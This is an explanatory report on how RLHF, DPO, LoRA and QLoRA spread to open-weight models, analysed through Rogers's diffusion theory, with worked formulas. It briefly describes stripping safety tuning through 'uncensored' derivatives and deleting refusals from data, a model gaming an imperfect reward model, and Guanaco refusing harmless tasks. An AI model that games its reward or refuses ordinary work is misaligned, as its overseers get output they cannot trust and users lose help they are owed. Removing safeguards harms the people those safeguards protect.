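# How the simplicity of alignment techniques shapes who aligns open-weight models, and how

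## Open-weight models, post-training and how techniques spread

An open-weight model is an AI model whose maker has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known open-weight language models. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so users can send the model text and get text back but cannot download or alter the weights themselves.

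Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. The maker can delete the files from its own page, but it cannot update or recall the copies other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy, such as a hospital, a rival company or a hobbyist with a gaming computer, can change the weights to create a derivative. The maker's decisions about how the model should behave, including which requests it should refuse, therefore last only as long as the people downstream leave them in place.

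How many people modify open-weight models depends partly on how difficult it is. In 2022, training a model on human judgements of its answers was a project for large laboratories. By late 2026, some changes to a model's behaviour take a single command. Easier methods might spread safety tuning, the training that reduces harmful answers, to small developers who could not afford it before. They might equally help people remove that training or give the model other values. Both can happen at once, so the balance between them matters, as does who does the tuning.

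### From base model to instruct model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a complex process of applying several training objectives, in various orders, to target particular capabilities. Developers usually release the result as an instruct model.

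Suppose a tenant types, "Write a short note to my landlord about the dripping kitchen tap." A base model treats this line as the opening of a document and continues it with whatever text tends to follow such a line. It might add "and ask him to come before Friday", or four more writing exercises, as if the line came from a school worksheet. Occasionally it writes the note. An instruct model writes the note and stops. The base model already has the necessary knowledge, since its training text contained plenty of letters to landlords, and post-training teaches it to treat the line as a request.

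The simplest way to instil that habit is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Somebody has to write every good answer, and the model gets no examples of worse ones. Preference pairs provide such examples by giving two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) calls these preferred and non-preferred completions. People also find comparison easier than grading. An annotator who cannot decide whether a note to a landlord deserves six or seven out of ten can usually pick the more courteous of two notes. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) likewise favours relative preferences over single ratings, on the grounds that they reflect human judgement better.

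To turn such choices into a training signal, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a numerical score, the reward r, and ties the scores to the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Developers use the formula in reverse to find the scores that make thousands of recorded choices most likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, trains a model against a reward learned this way.

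### Three activities under one name

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a work on generative models, describes the goal of alignment as steering a pretrained model toward outputs that humans prefer. For a closed model, the maker decides which humans' preferences count. Once the weights are public, anyone who trains a derivative can decide, and "aligning" then covers activities that have little in common except their tools.

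One is making the model helpful. The tenant gets a usable note, and the developer may never have given a thought to harm.

Safety tuning is separate from helpfulness training. A model trained only to be helpful may well comply if a tenant asks for an anonymous letter threatening to burn down the landlord's house, because it has been trained to write the letters people request. Safety tuning adds training on requests like this, where the better answer is to refuse or perhaps to offer to write a stern complaint instead.

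In retargeting, somebody replaces the values or limits that the maker chose. A tenants' union might want a model that cites the tenant's legal rights in every letter, and a letting agency might want one that plays down repairs. Retargeting can tighten a model's limits, loosen them or tilt its opinions. The online community that shares these models calls a derivative "uncensored" if it refuses little or nothing.

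The same training methods serve all three purposes, with different data for each. The purposes also interfere with one another. *Natural Language Processing* lists, as one of the main problems of RLHF, that too much emphasis on safety can suppress useful but debatable statements. If a model refuses to draft a tenant's letter about withholding rent, the tenant has a real complaint, and someone who retrains it to comply may only want a more helpful model. So a rise in the number of people using an "alignment method" is not by itself evidence of a rise in safety tuning.

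### Rogers's theory of diffusion

The standard account of how new practices spread is *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), by the communication scholar Everett Rogers. He defines diffusion as a process in which members of a social system communicate an innovation to one another through certain channels over time. An innovation is anything its potential adopters perceive as new. Rogers rejected the belief, common among inventors, that good ideas spread on their merits alone. In 1601, for example, the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but by halfway through the voyage 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died, mostly of scurvy. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795.

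Rogers explains differences in how quickly innovations spread mainly by five attributes. Nobody appears to have published a study applying them to alignment methods, so the right-hand column below is this report's own untested application.

| Attribute | Rogers's meaning | For a tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better adopters think it is than what it replaces | Better answers, or the same answers for less money |
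| Compatibility | How well it fits adopters' values, experience and needs | Fits the developer's software and data, and their view of what a model should refuse |
| Complexity | How hard adopters find it to understand and use | Models to run at once, settings to adjust, failures to diagnose |
| Trialability | How easily adopters can try it on a small scale | A test on a small model with one graphics card |
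| Observability | How easily other people can see the results | Sample answers or test scores posted online |

The closest thing to a rival account is *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which borrows from evolutionary biology. It reports that RLHF dominated for about 18 months and its successor, direct preference optimization, for about 12, with later variants of the method evolving within weeks. It also finds a clear trend toward simpler training set-ups. The paper describes how methods succeed one another but doesn't cover who adopts them or for what purposes, which is the subject of Rogers's theory.

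Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. In the study that founded the field, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross traced the spread of hybrid seed corn among 259 Iowa farmers. After five years, 10 percent had adopted it; three years later, 40 percent had; by 1941, all but two had. Rogers (1983), in an earlier edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, divides adopters into five groups by when they adopt: innovators (the first 2.5 percent), early adopters (13.5 percent), early majority (34 percent), late majority (34 percent) and laggards (16 percent). These percentages follow from how he divides a normal curve, so they are not empirical findings. His descriptions of the groups are more informative. Innovators have the money to absorb failures and the skill to handle complex technical knowledge. Neighbours respect early adopters and consult them before trying anything new. The late majority wait until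 most others have adopted. Rogers thought that once adoption passes about 20 or 25 percent, it is probably impossible to stop.

### Reinvention and imposed safeguards

In 1954 Rogers asked an Iowa farmer whether he used a certain weed spray. The farmer described in detail his own unusual ways of using it, but Rogers recorded him simply as an "adopter". Researchers didn't begin to study what they called re-invention, the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt it, until the 1970s. Hybrid corn allows very little re-invention because its vigour lies in the first generation of seed. Other innovations allow a great deal, and Rogers holds that these spread faster and stay in use longer.

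Open weights must be close to the far end of that scale. People can adopt a model for its abilities and discard the behavior its maker gave it, so counting all of these people as adopters of a safety-tuned model repeats the mistake with the weed spray.

Rogers also separates innovations that individuals choose from those that an authority imposes. Imposed ones generally spread fastest, but people may circumvent them. He gives the example of a 1974 US federal law that required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. The public disliked it so much that Congress reversed the law. A model's safety tuning is similarly imposed on users, because its maker chooses it and builds it in. But unlike the drivers, who had to wait for Congress, anyone who holds the weights can change the tuning themselves with only a technique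 and a computer.

Rogers calls seat belts a preventive innovation, one that people adopt to avoid an unwanted event that may never happen. Such innovations spread slowly because the reward is distant and invisible. Safety tuning by a small developer fits this description well, since success means that harm doesn't occur, and much of the benefit goes to strangers. The effect of loosening a model's limits, by contrast, is visible from the first question. An easier method makes both less complex, but Rogers's theory gives no reason to expect adoption of both to rise equally.

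### How good the evidence for the theory is

The main independent check on the attributes is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Tornatzky and Klein (1982), which reviewed 75 articles on the characteristics of innovations. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationship to adoption. Trialability and observability were not among the top three. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* (2014), a later meta-analysis, still takes the same three as its starting point.

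Rogers was more doubtful about complexity. In 1983 he called the research evidence on it "far from conclusive", though he kept the rule that complex ideas spread more slowly, and in 2003 he singled out relative advantage and compatibility as particularly important. The two positions are compatible, since a relationship can be consistent but weak. Simplicity probably helps alignment methods spread somewhat, but it is a poor explanation for why a particular method spread until someone has checked whether the method was also cheaper, better or a closer fit with what developers already had.

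It is hard to test whether simpler techniques spread faster. Rogers reports that five attributes of an innovation, including its complexity, account for 49 to 87 percent of the variation in speed of adoption across the studies he collected. But most studies of relative advantage, another of the five, looked at American commercial farmers, and researchers have usually measured the attributes after the innovation had spread, when people who already use it tend to find it easy. Innovations also spread together, as when farmers took up new seed, fertiliser and pesticide at the same time. A tuning method likewise tends to arrive with a software library and a ready-made data set, so it is hard to tell which of the three led people to adopt it.

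Rogers counts pro-innovation bias among the most serious shortcomings of diffusion research. This is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, soon, and without altering or rejecting it. He attributes the bias to research sponsors, who are often in the business of promoting the innovation, and to the evidence, since failed innovations leave few traces to study. His worst example is bottle feeding, which multinational companies promoted to poor mothers in developing countries through campaigns based partly on diffusion research. In many of these countries, the share of babies fed by bottle rose from 5 percent to more than 50. Bottle feeding made children ill in families that lacked clean water or couldn't afford enough powdered milk, and many of the children died.

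With open-weight models, the bias may lead a safety researcher to count every easier alignment method as a gain for safety, or an enthusiast for open models to count every derivative as a gain for freedom. Rogers's remedy is to study rejection and abandonment as closely as adoption, and to accept that rejecting or abandoning a technique may be reasonable from the person's point of view.

### What a model hub records

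Most of the available evidence on derivatives comes from model hubs, which are sites where people share weights, and especially from Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, a folder of files with a descriptive page. The uploader can add tags, such as language, task or model family, and can name the parent model it was derived from. The site also counts downloads and likes. Researchers can use these records to draw family trees of models and date their branches.

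*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, spring 2026) reports that in 2025 the site had 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public data sets. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 models, one in ten thousand, account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. A technique used in thousands of repositories could therefore account for far fewer downloads than one used in a handful.

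None of the records shows how many people use a model. The figure of 13 million covers the whole site and cannot be broken down by model. Repository counts measure what is published. One hobbyist may convert a single model into several compressed formats for ordinary computers, a practice known as repackaging, and post each as a separate repository. Small add-ons called adapters can also have their own repositories. A company, meanwhile, may serve a million customers from weights it never uploads. Download counts measure file transfers. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems, such as test servers that fetch the same model repeatedly, inflate the counts for small models, and that likes do not always reflect usage. Copies shared outside the site are not recorded there.

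Tags and parent names depend on what uploaders enter, and counting by one rather than the other can change the result considerably. Hugging Face attributes more than 113,000 derivatives to Alibaba's Qwen family, but more than 200,000 models have a Qwen tag.

The share of all downloads is also a poor guide to how people tune conversational models, because many downloads have nothing to do with chatbots. The median downloaded model had only 406 million parameters in 2025, up from 326 million in 2023, although the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion. According to Hugging Face, models with hundreds of millions of parameters are used for tasks such as search, tagging and document processing, where refusing a request is seldom an issue.

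Hub records are better at showing what exists, when it first appeared and who published it. They can also show change over time if the counting method stays the same. Hugging Face, drawing on research by Longpre and colleagues, reports that industry's share of model development fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to roughly 37 percent in 2025, while independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17 to 39 percent. Many of these individuals and small groups compress, adapt and redistribute models that others trained. Some of their growing share must therefore come from repackaging, which makes a model easier to run without giving it new values or limits.

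## 2022 to mid-2023: imitation and adapters while RLHF stayed with large labs

In March 2022 OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, into an instruct model called InstructGPT. Most later alignment work either copied this method or tried to avoid it. Although the method was public, for more than a year very few outsiders managed to carry it out.

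### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors made up themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples by supervised fine-tuning.

The second step produced a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, so ranking is a quick way to collect them. The researchers then trained the reward model to make this quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

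loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r_better − r_worse)) ]

The bracketed term is the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers the better answer. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores that answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

The third step needed no new labels. The model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits how far a single update can shift the model. It also relies on a value model, which estimates the score to expect, so that the algorithm can reinforce answers that turn out better than expected. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

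average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of [ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The model being trained assigns the answer probability π(y|x), and the model from the first step assigns it probability π₀(y|x).

The middle term is a penalty for drifting from that starting model. It is zero for an answer to which both models assign the same probability. For an answer that training has made ten times as likely, it is β times 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like. If contractors tended to pick the more courteous of two notes to a landlord, a model trained without the penalty might learn to open with three paragraphs of thanks and hardly mention the tap, because each extra courtesy raises the reward slightly. A larger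 β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

In the last term, z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because PPO alone made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this decline an "alignment tax" and warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high one.

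The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the training did little to make the model refuse anything. OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, and Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. RLHF therefore began mainly as helpfulness training, though the researchers noted that the same technique could teach a model to refuse, and they planned to try it.

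### Why outsiders struggled to copy it

RLHF looked to OpenAI as if it took little computation compared with pretraining. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's computation at a thousand trillion operations per second), while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. That comparison makes sense for a company that has just paid for pretraining, but someone who downloads a base model gets the pretraining free and only has to compare tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about a twelfth as much as RLHF.

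RLHF also needs more memory, because PPO keeps four models running at once. A common rule of thumb allows 16 bytes of graphics-card memory for each parameter in training: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that steady the adjustments. A frozen parameter needs only its own 2 bytes. For models of 7 billion parameters, the sum is:

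| Model | What it does | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers; the model that people will use | In training | 112 GB |
| Value model | Estimates the score to expect | In training | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Serves as the starting point for the drift penalty | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Scores the answers | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

That fills at least four 80 GB data-centre cards, not counting the working memory the text takes up. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the memory listed in the first row. A 24 GB gaming card is too small for either.

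Memory alone cannot explain why RLHF stayed with large labs. The university teams that tuned the best-known open models of early 2023 rented eight large GPUs at a time, which by this estimate could have held all four models, but they lacked preference data and a dependable way to run PPO.

Collecting the data required an organisation. OpenAI trained its contractors, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, yet the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The largest open effort, OpenAssistant, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write and rate conversations and did not publish the results until April 2023.

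PPO was also hard to run reliably. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter model with a reward model of only 6 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a full-sized one "could be unstable". The researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to build open replications, and most models that people called aligned had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. Little had improved by 2024, when Lambert reported in his newsletter, Interconnects, that prominent friends in the field considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken". His team needed several weeks to get PPO working, and he thought the results were the first decent open PPO models since perhaps April 2023.

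These recollections come mostly from one well-placed person, but engineers at Meta had similar misgivings. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) quotes the company's Llama 2 team as writing that reinforcement learning was "known for its instability" but proved highly effective for its cost and time. Meta, however, had the staff and machines to get past the unstable stage.

### Imitation: Alpaca and Vicuna

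A team with a base model but no annotators could get example answers from a closed model. In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of strong base models, to researchers. On 13 March a Stanford group released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that followed instructions. The group started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, showed samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a closed instruct model, and had it generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight 80 GB GPUs and cost less than $100.

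Five of the student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and the judges had built Alpaca themselves, but the result was surprising for a model that cost $600 to make.

LMSYS, a group with members at several universities, released Vicuna 17 days later. It adapted Alpaca's training code to handle long conversations and trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT dialogues that users had posted on ShareGPT. Training cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $300 for the 13-billion one, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). The larger model would have cost around $1,000 without the use of discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's ratings of answers to 80 questions,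 but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

In Rogers's terms, imitation had nearly all the attributes that RLHF lacked. It cost little to try and needed only ordinary training code, and anyone could judge the results in an online demo. It was also easy to re-invent, as Vicuna showed 17 days after Alpaca by using the same method with different data. However, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, which was one reason the Stanford group limited Alpaca to academic research.

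Neither team set out to do safety tuning. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and they put a content filter on their demo, knowing that it would protect nobody once people trained their own copies. LMSYS likewise warned that it had not sufficiently optimised Vicuna for safety. *TuCo*, a later study of what fine-tuning contributes to a model's answers, lists Vicuna among the models whose makers tuned them only to follow instructions, and contrasts it with Llama 2, whose training included safety data. (*TuCo* (2025) draws the line by looking at what went into each model's training set.)

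Vicuna-style models nevertheless learned to refuse some requests. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do so, and the conversations that users shared included its refusals. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the responses in its data, including refusals. The LMSYS team removed some inappropriate and low-quality conversations, but OpenAI, not LMSYS, had decided which requests to decline.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from ShareGPT, to test how closely imitation could reproduce a closed model. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had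 learned ChatGPT's style, including its frequent lists and confident tone, but not its knowledge. Their answers also became less toxic with more imitation data, as the models learned to abstain the way ChatGPT does.

This result is encouraging for anyone hoping that easier methods will spread safety tuning, because a few hundred dollars' worth of training transferred some of OpenAI's safety work to models whose developers had done none. But the experiment measured rude and hateful text, which is a poor guide to whether a model will help with something dangerous. It also imitated ChatGPT, so its findings apply less to Alpaca, which was trained on an older model's outputs and whose developers reported toxic and stereotyped answers. Safety behaviour learned from the data can also be removed by editing the data, and by April 2023 hobbyists were already deleting refusals from such data sets before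 training.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Imitation made the data cheap, but full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model still took 112 GB of memory. The remedy had been available since 2021, when researchers at Microsoft published low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix W₀ and learning only a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied together:

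W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. For a correction of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the original. Their product, BA, is the same size as the original matrix, but its entries can't vary independently. LoRA works only if useful changes to a model are simple enough to fit that restriction, and in tests by Hu and colleagues it did about as well as full fine-tuning.

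LoRA saves memory because only the parameters being trained need gradients, precise copies and running averages, so nearly every parameter drops from 16 bytes to the 2 bytes of a frozen one. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, which is what 175 billion frozen parameters occupy. The file that stores the change shrank even more, from 350 GB to 35 MB. Anyone who already has the base model can download such an adapter in moments, add it to the weights, and subtract it again to restore the original. For people who share derivatives, this was at least as useful as the memory saving.

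The frozen weights now took up most of the memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., May 2023) reduced them from 16 bits each to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight. Since the weights of a trained network cluster around zero in a bell curve, QLoRA spaces these values so that each represents an equal share of the weights. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it calculates with them, and trains only the LoRA adapter, which stays at full precision.

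*QLoRA* estimates that ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per parameter rather than the 16 used above. With QLoRA, that model was fine-tuned on a single 48 GB card in 24 hours, and a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer card in under 12. Other measurements agree. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for finance, tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about 43 GB, and a survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), gives about 12 GB for the smallest LLaMA, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning.

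There is less evidence for the claim that QLoRA loses no quality. Dettmers and colleagues made most of their comparisons with full fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters. For the large LLaMA models, they compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA because their hardware could not handle full fine-tuning. Their best chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions as judged by GPT-4, with a margin of error of more than four points. On a larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT did slightly better.

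In principle, adapters could also have reduced the memory RLHF needed. Switching off the adapter turns the model in training back into the frozen starting model, so PPO would not need a separate copy for the drift penalty. But Dettmers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Even where their data included human rankings, they kept only the top-ranked answers.

Developers who skipped RLHF did not clearly lose anything by it. OpenAssistant's volunteers had used RLHF to train a 33-billion-parameter model that reached 94.9 percent of ChatGPT's score. The Guanaco model of the same size, trained on the same conversations without RLHF, reached 97.8 percent. The margins of error overlap, and the gap may reflect how hard RLHF was to get right rather than any weakness in the method. Either way, developers in mid-2023 had little evidence that RLHF was worth the extra effort.

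Guanaco also learned unintended refusals, sometimes declining harmless tasks for no apparent reason, such as reversing the words in a sentence. Some of its answers describe it as "an AI language model", a stock phrase of ChatGPT's, although OpenAssistant's guidelines forbade contributors to use GPT models. Perhaps some volunteers had pasted in ChatGPT's answers despite the rule, or had come to think that an assistant should talk that way.

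### Who was aligning open models by mid-2023

Lambert's timeline of the period, Guanaco and Llama 2-Chat together give a fair picture of the best-known efforts, but they leave out the many lesser-known derivatives on model hubs.

| 2023 | Model | Who tuned it | Main data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Alpaca | Stanford researchers | 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003 | SFT |
| March | Vicuna | LMSYS | 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations | SFT |
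| April | Koala | Berkeley researchers | A mixture, including Alpaca's data and ChatGPT conversations | SFT |
| April | Dolly | Databricks, a software company | 15,000 answers written by people | SFT |
| April | OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 161,443 messages with ratings | SFT, and RLHF for some versions |
| April | StableVicuna | CarperAI and Stability AI | OpenAssistant's data and public preference pairs | SFT, then PPO |
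| May | Guanaco | University of Washington researchers | OpenAssistant's data | SFT with QLoRA |
| July | Llama 2-Chat | Meta | Meta's own annotations | SFT, then repeated RLHF |

Most of these groups were academics or volunteers, and nearly all relied on supervised fine-tuning to get a usable assistant. Lambert calls StableVicuna the first open RLHF model and "ahead of its time". It was trained partly on preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to make a model both helpful and harmless. Koala's training data also drew on these pairs. Direct preference optimization, which would let small teams train on such pairs without PPO, did not appear until the end of May 2023.

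Llama 2-Chat was the exception in both method and purpose. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes several months of work. Meta's team began with supervised fine-tuning on examples that included refusals. In one, the user asks for a brutal, sweary roast of themselves, and the answer declines and suggests constructive feedback instead. The team then ran rounds of RLHF, some using rejection sampling (generating several answers and training on the one the reward model scores highest) and others using PPO. The team kept collecting new preference pairs as the model improved, because a reward model trained on an old version's answers becomes unreliable on a new one's.

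Meta also commissioned safety annotations and had testers try to provoke harmful answers. Human raters judged replies to about 2,000 hostile prompts, and Llama 2-Chat compared well with open and closed rivals. Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards behind those ratings probably favoured their own models, and that they tested only in English. They also held back a 34-billion-parameter version because they lacked time to test it sufficiently.

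In July 2023, Llama 2-Chat had the most thorough safety tuning of any prominent open-weight model. Meta had done that tuning itself with RLHF, an expensive method that outsiders had failed to reproduce. It advised developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying the model. Meta also released the Llama 2 base models, so a developer with a QLoRA script and a set of example answers could start from weights that had not been through Meta's safety tuning.

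## May 2023 to 2024: direct preference optimization and why it spread

At the end of May 2023, two months before Llama 2-Chat came out, a group at Stanford published a way to train a model on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a procedure close to supervised fine-tuning from the same objective as RLHF. Within about a year, direct preference optimization (DPO) was popular among developers of open models, and some large companies had adopted it too.

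### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Leaving aside the pretraining term that OpenAI added, RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

As before, π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen reference model, and β sets the price of drifting away from it.

PPO approaches the best π by trial and error, but the best π also has an exact formula, which researchers had worked out before DPO. To find it, divide the expression by −β, so that the aim is now to make it small, and move the reward inside the logarithm:

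average of log [ π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The denominator takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up according to the reward. The scaled numbers don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z(x), fixes this, and it changes the expression only by log Z(x), which is the same whatever π is. The rest of the expression is then a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the distributions are identical. The best model is therefore:

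π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives each half the time. The first answer has a reward of 0.1, the second has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The scaling factors are e¹, or 2.72, and e⁰, or 1, so the best model gives the first answer 73 percent of the time.

With real text nobody can do this sum, because Z(x) covers every possible answer. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers that are 100 pieces long. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

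r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

An answer's reward is now the sum of two terms. The first is a log-ratio that measures how much more likely the best model is to give the answer than the reference model is. The second depends only on the prompt, and nobody can compute it. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so the second term cancels.

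The last step is to put the model in training in place of π* and look for the weights that make people's recorded choices most likely. That gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−m) ]

m = β · log( π(y_better|x) / π₀(y_better|x) ) − β · log( π(y_worse|x) / π₀(y_worse|x) )

This is the loss OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, with log-ratios in place of scores. The language model serves as its own reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, it can still represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula can express.

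### One pair, worked through

Say a developer wants shorter answers. The prompt is a request for a note to a landlord about a dripping tap, and the two responses are a two-sentence note, marked as better, and a three-paragraph note. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. Therefore m is zero, the predicted chance that a person prefers the short note is 50 percent, and the loss is 0.693.

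After some training, the short note's log-probability has risen by 2 against the reference, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before. The long note's has fallen by 1, which makes it a little over a third as likely. With β at 0.1:

m = 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3

The predicted chance is now 57.4 percent and the loss is 0.554. Further updates push the two notes apart slightly less strongly, because the size of each push depends on the probability the model still gives the wrong order (50 percent at first, 42.6 percent now). Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

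With β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios must grow from 3 to about 29 before the model assigns a 95 percent probability to people preferring the short note. At 0.5, a gap of about 6 is enough, so the model stays closer to the reference.

If the developer had marked the long note as better, the same two shifts would give a loss of 0.854, and training would push toward longer notes. The formula does not refer to brevity, courtesy or harm. Its only information about values is which answer somebody marked as better, so the same code works whether a developer marks refusals of dangerous requests as better or worse.

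### What DPO saves, and the first tests

DPO needs only two of the four models that PPO keeps in memory, the one being trained and the frozen reference. With 7 billion parameters each, these two models take up 126 GB in total, half of what PPO requires, and fit on two 80 GB GPUs.

A developer can reduce DPO's memory use further. The preference pairs don't change during training, so the reference model's log-probabilities for them don't either. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert recommends computing them once before training. The developer can then remove the reference model from memory, and DPO needs the same 112 GB as full supervised fine-tuning. Using a LoRA adapter also makes a separate reference copy unnecessary, and makes it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB gaming card.

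DPO also removes the slowest part of PPO, in which the model generates new answers throughout training. The DPO loss takes four lines in the original code.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, a small model continued film reviews in a positive tone. DPO earned more reward than PPO at any given distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In the second, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time.

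The third task, answering questions in a dialogue, is weaker evidence. The team took a PPO model from a public source but could not get it to beat an untuned base model, so they used a different method as a stand-in for PPO. The inventors of DPO also ran all the comparisons themselves, on models of no more than 6 billion parameters. They reported that DPO needed almost no adjustment of its settings.

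### A slow start, then Zephyr

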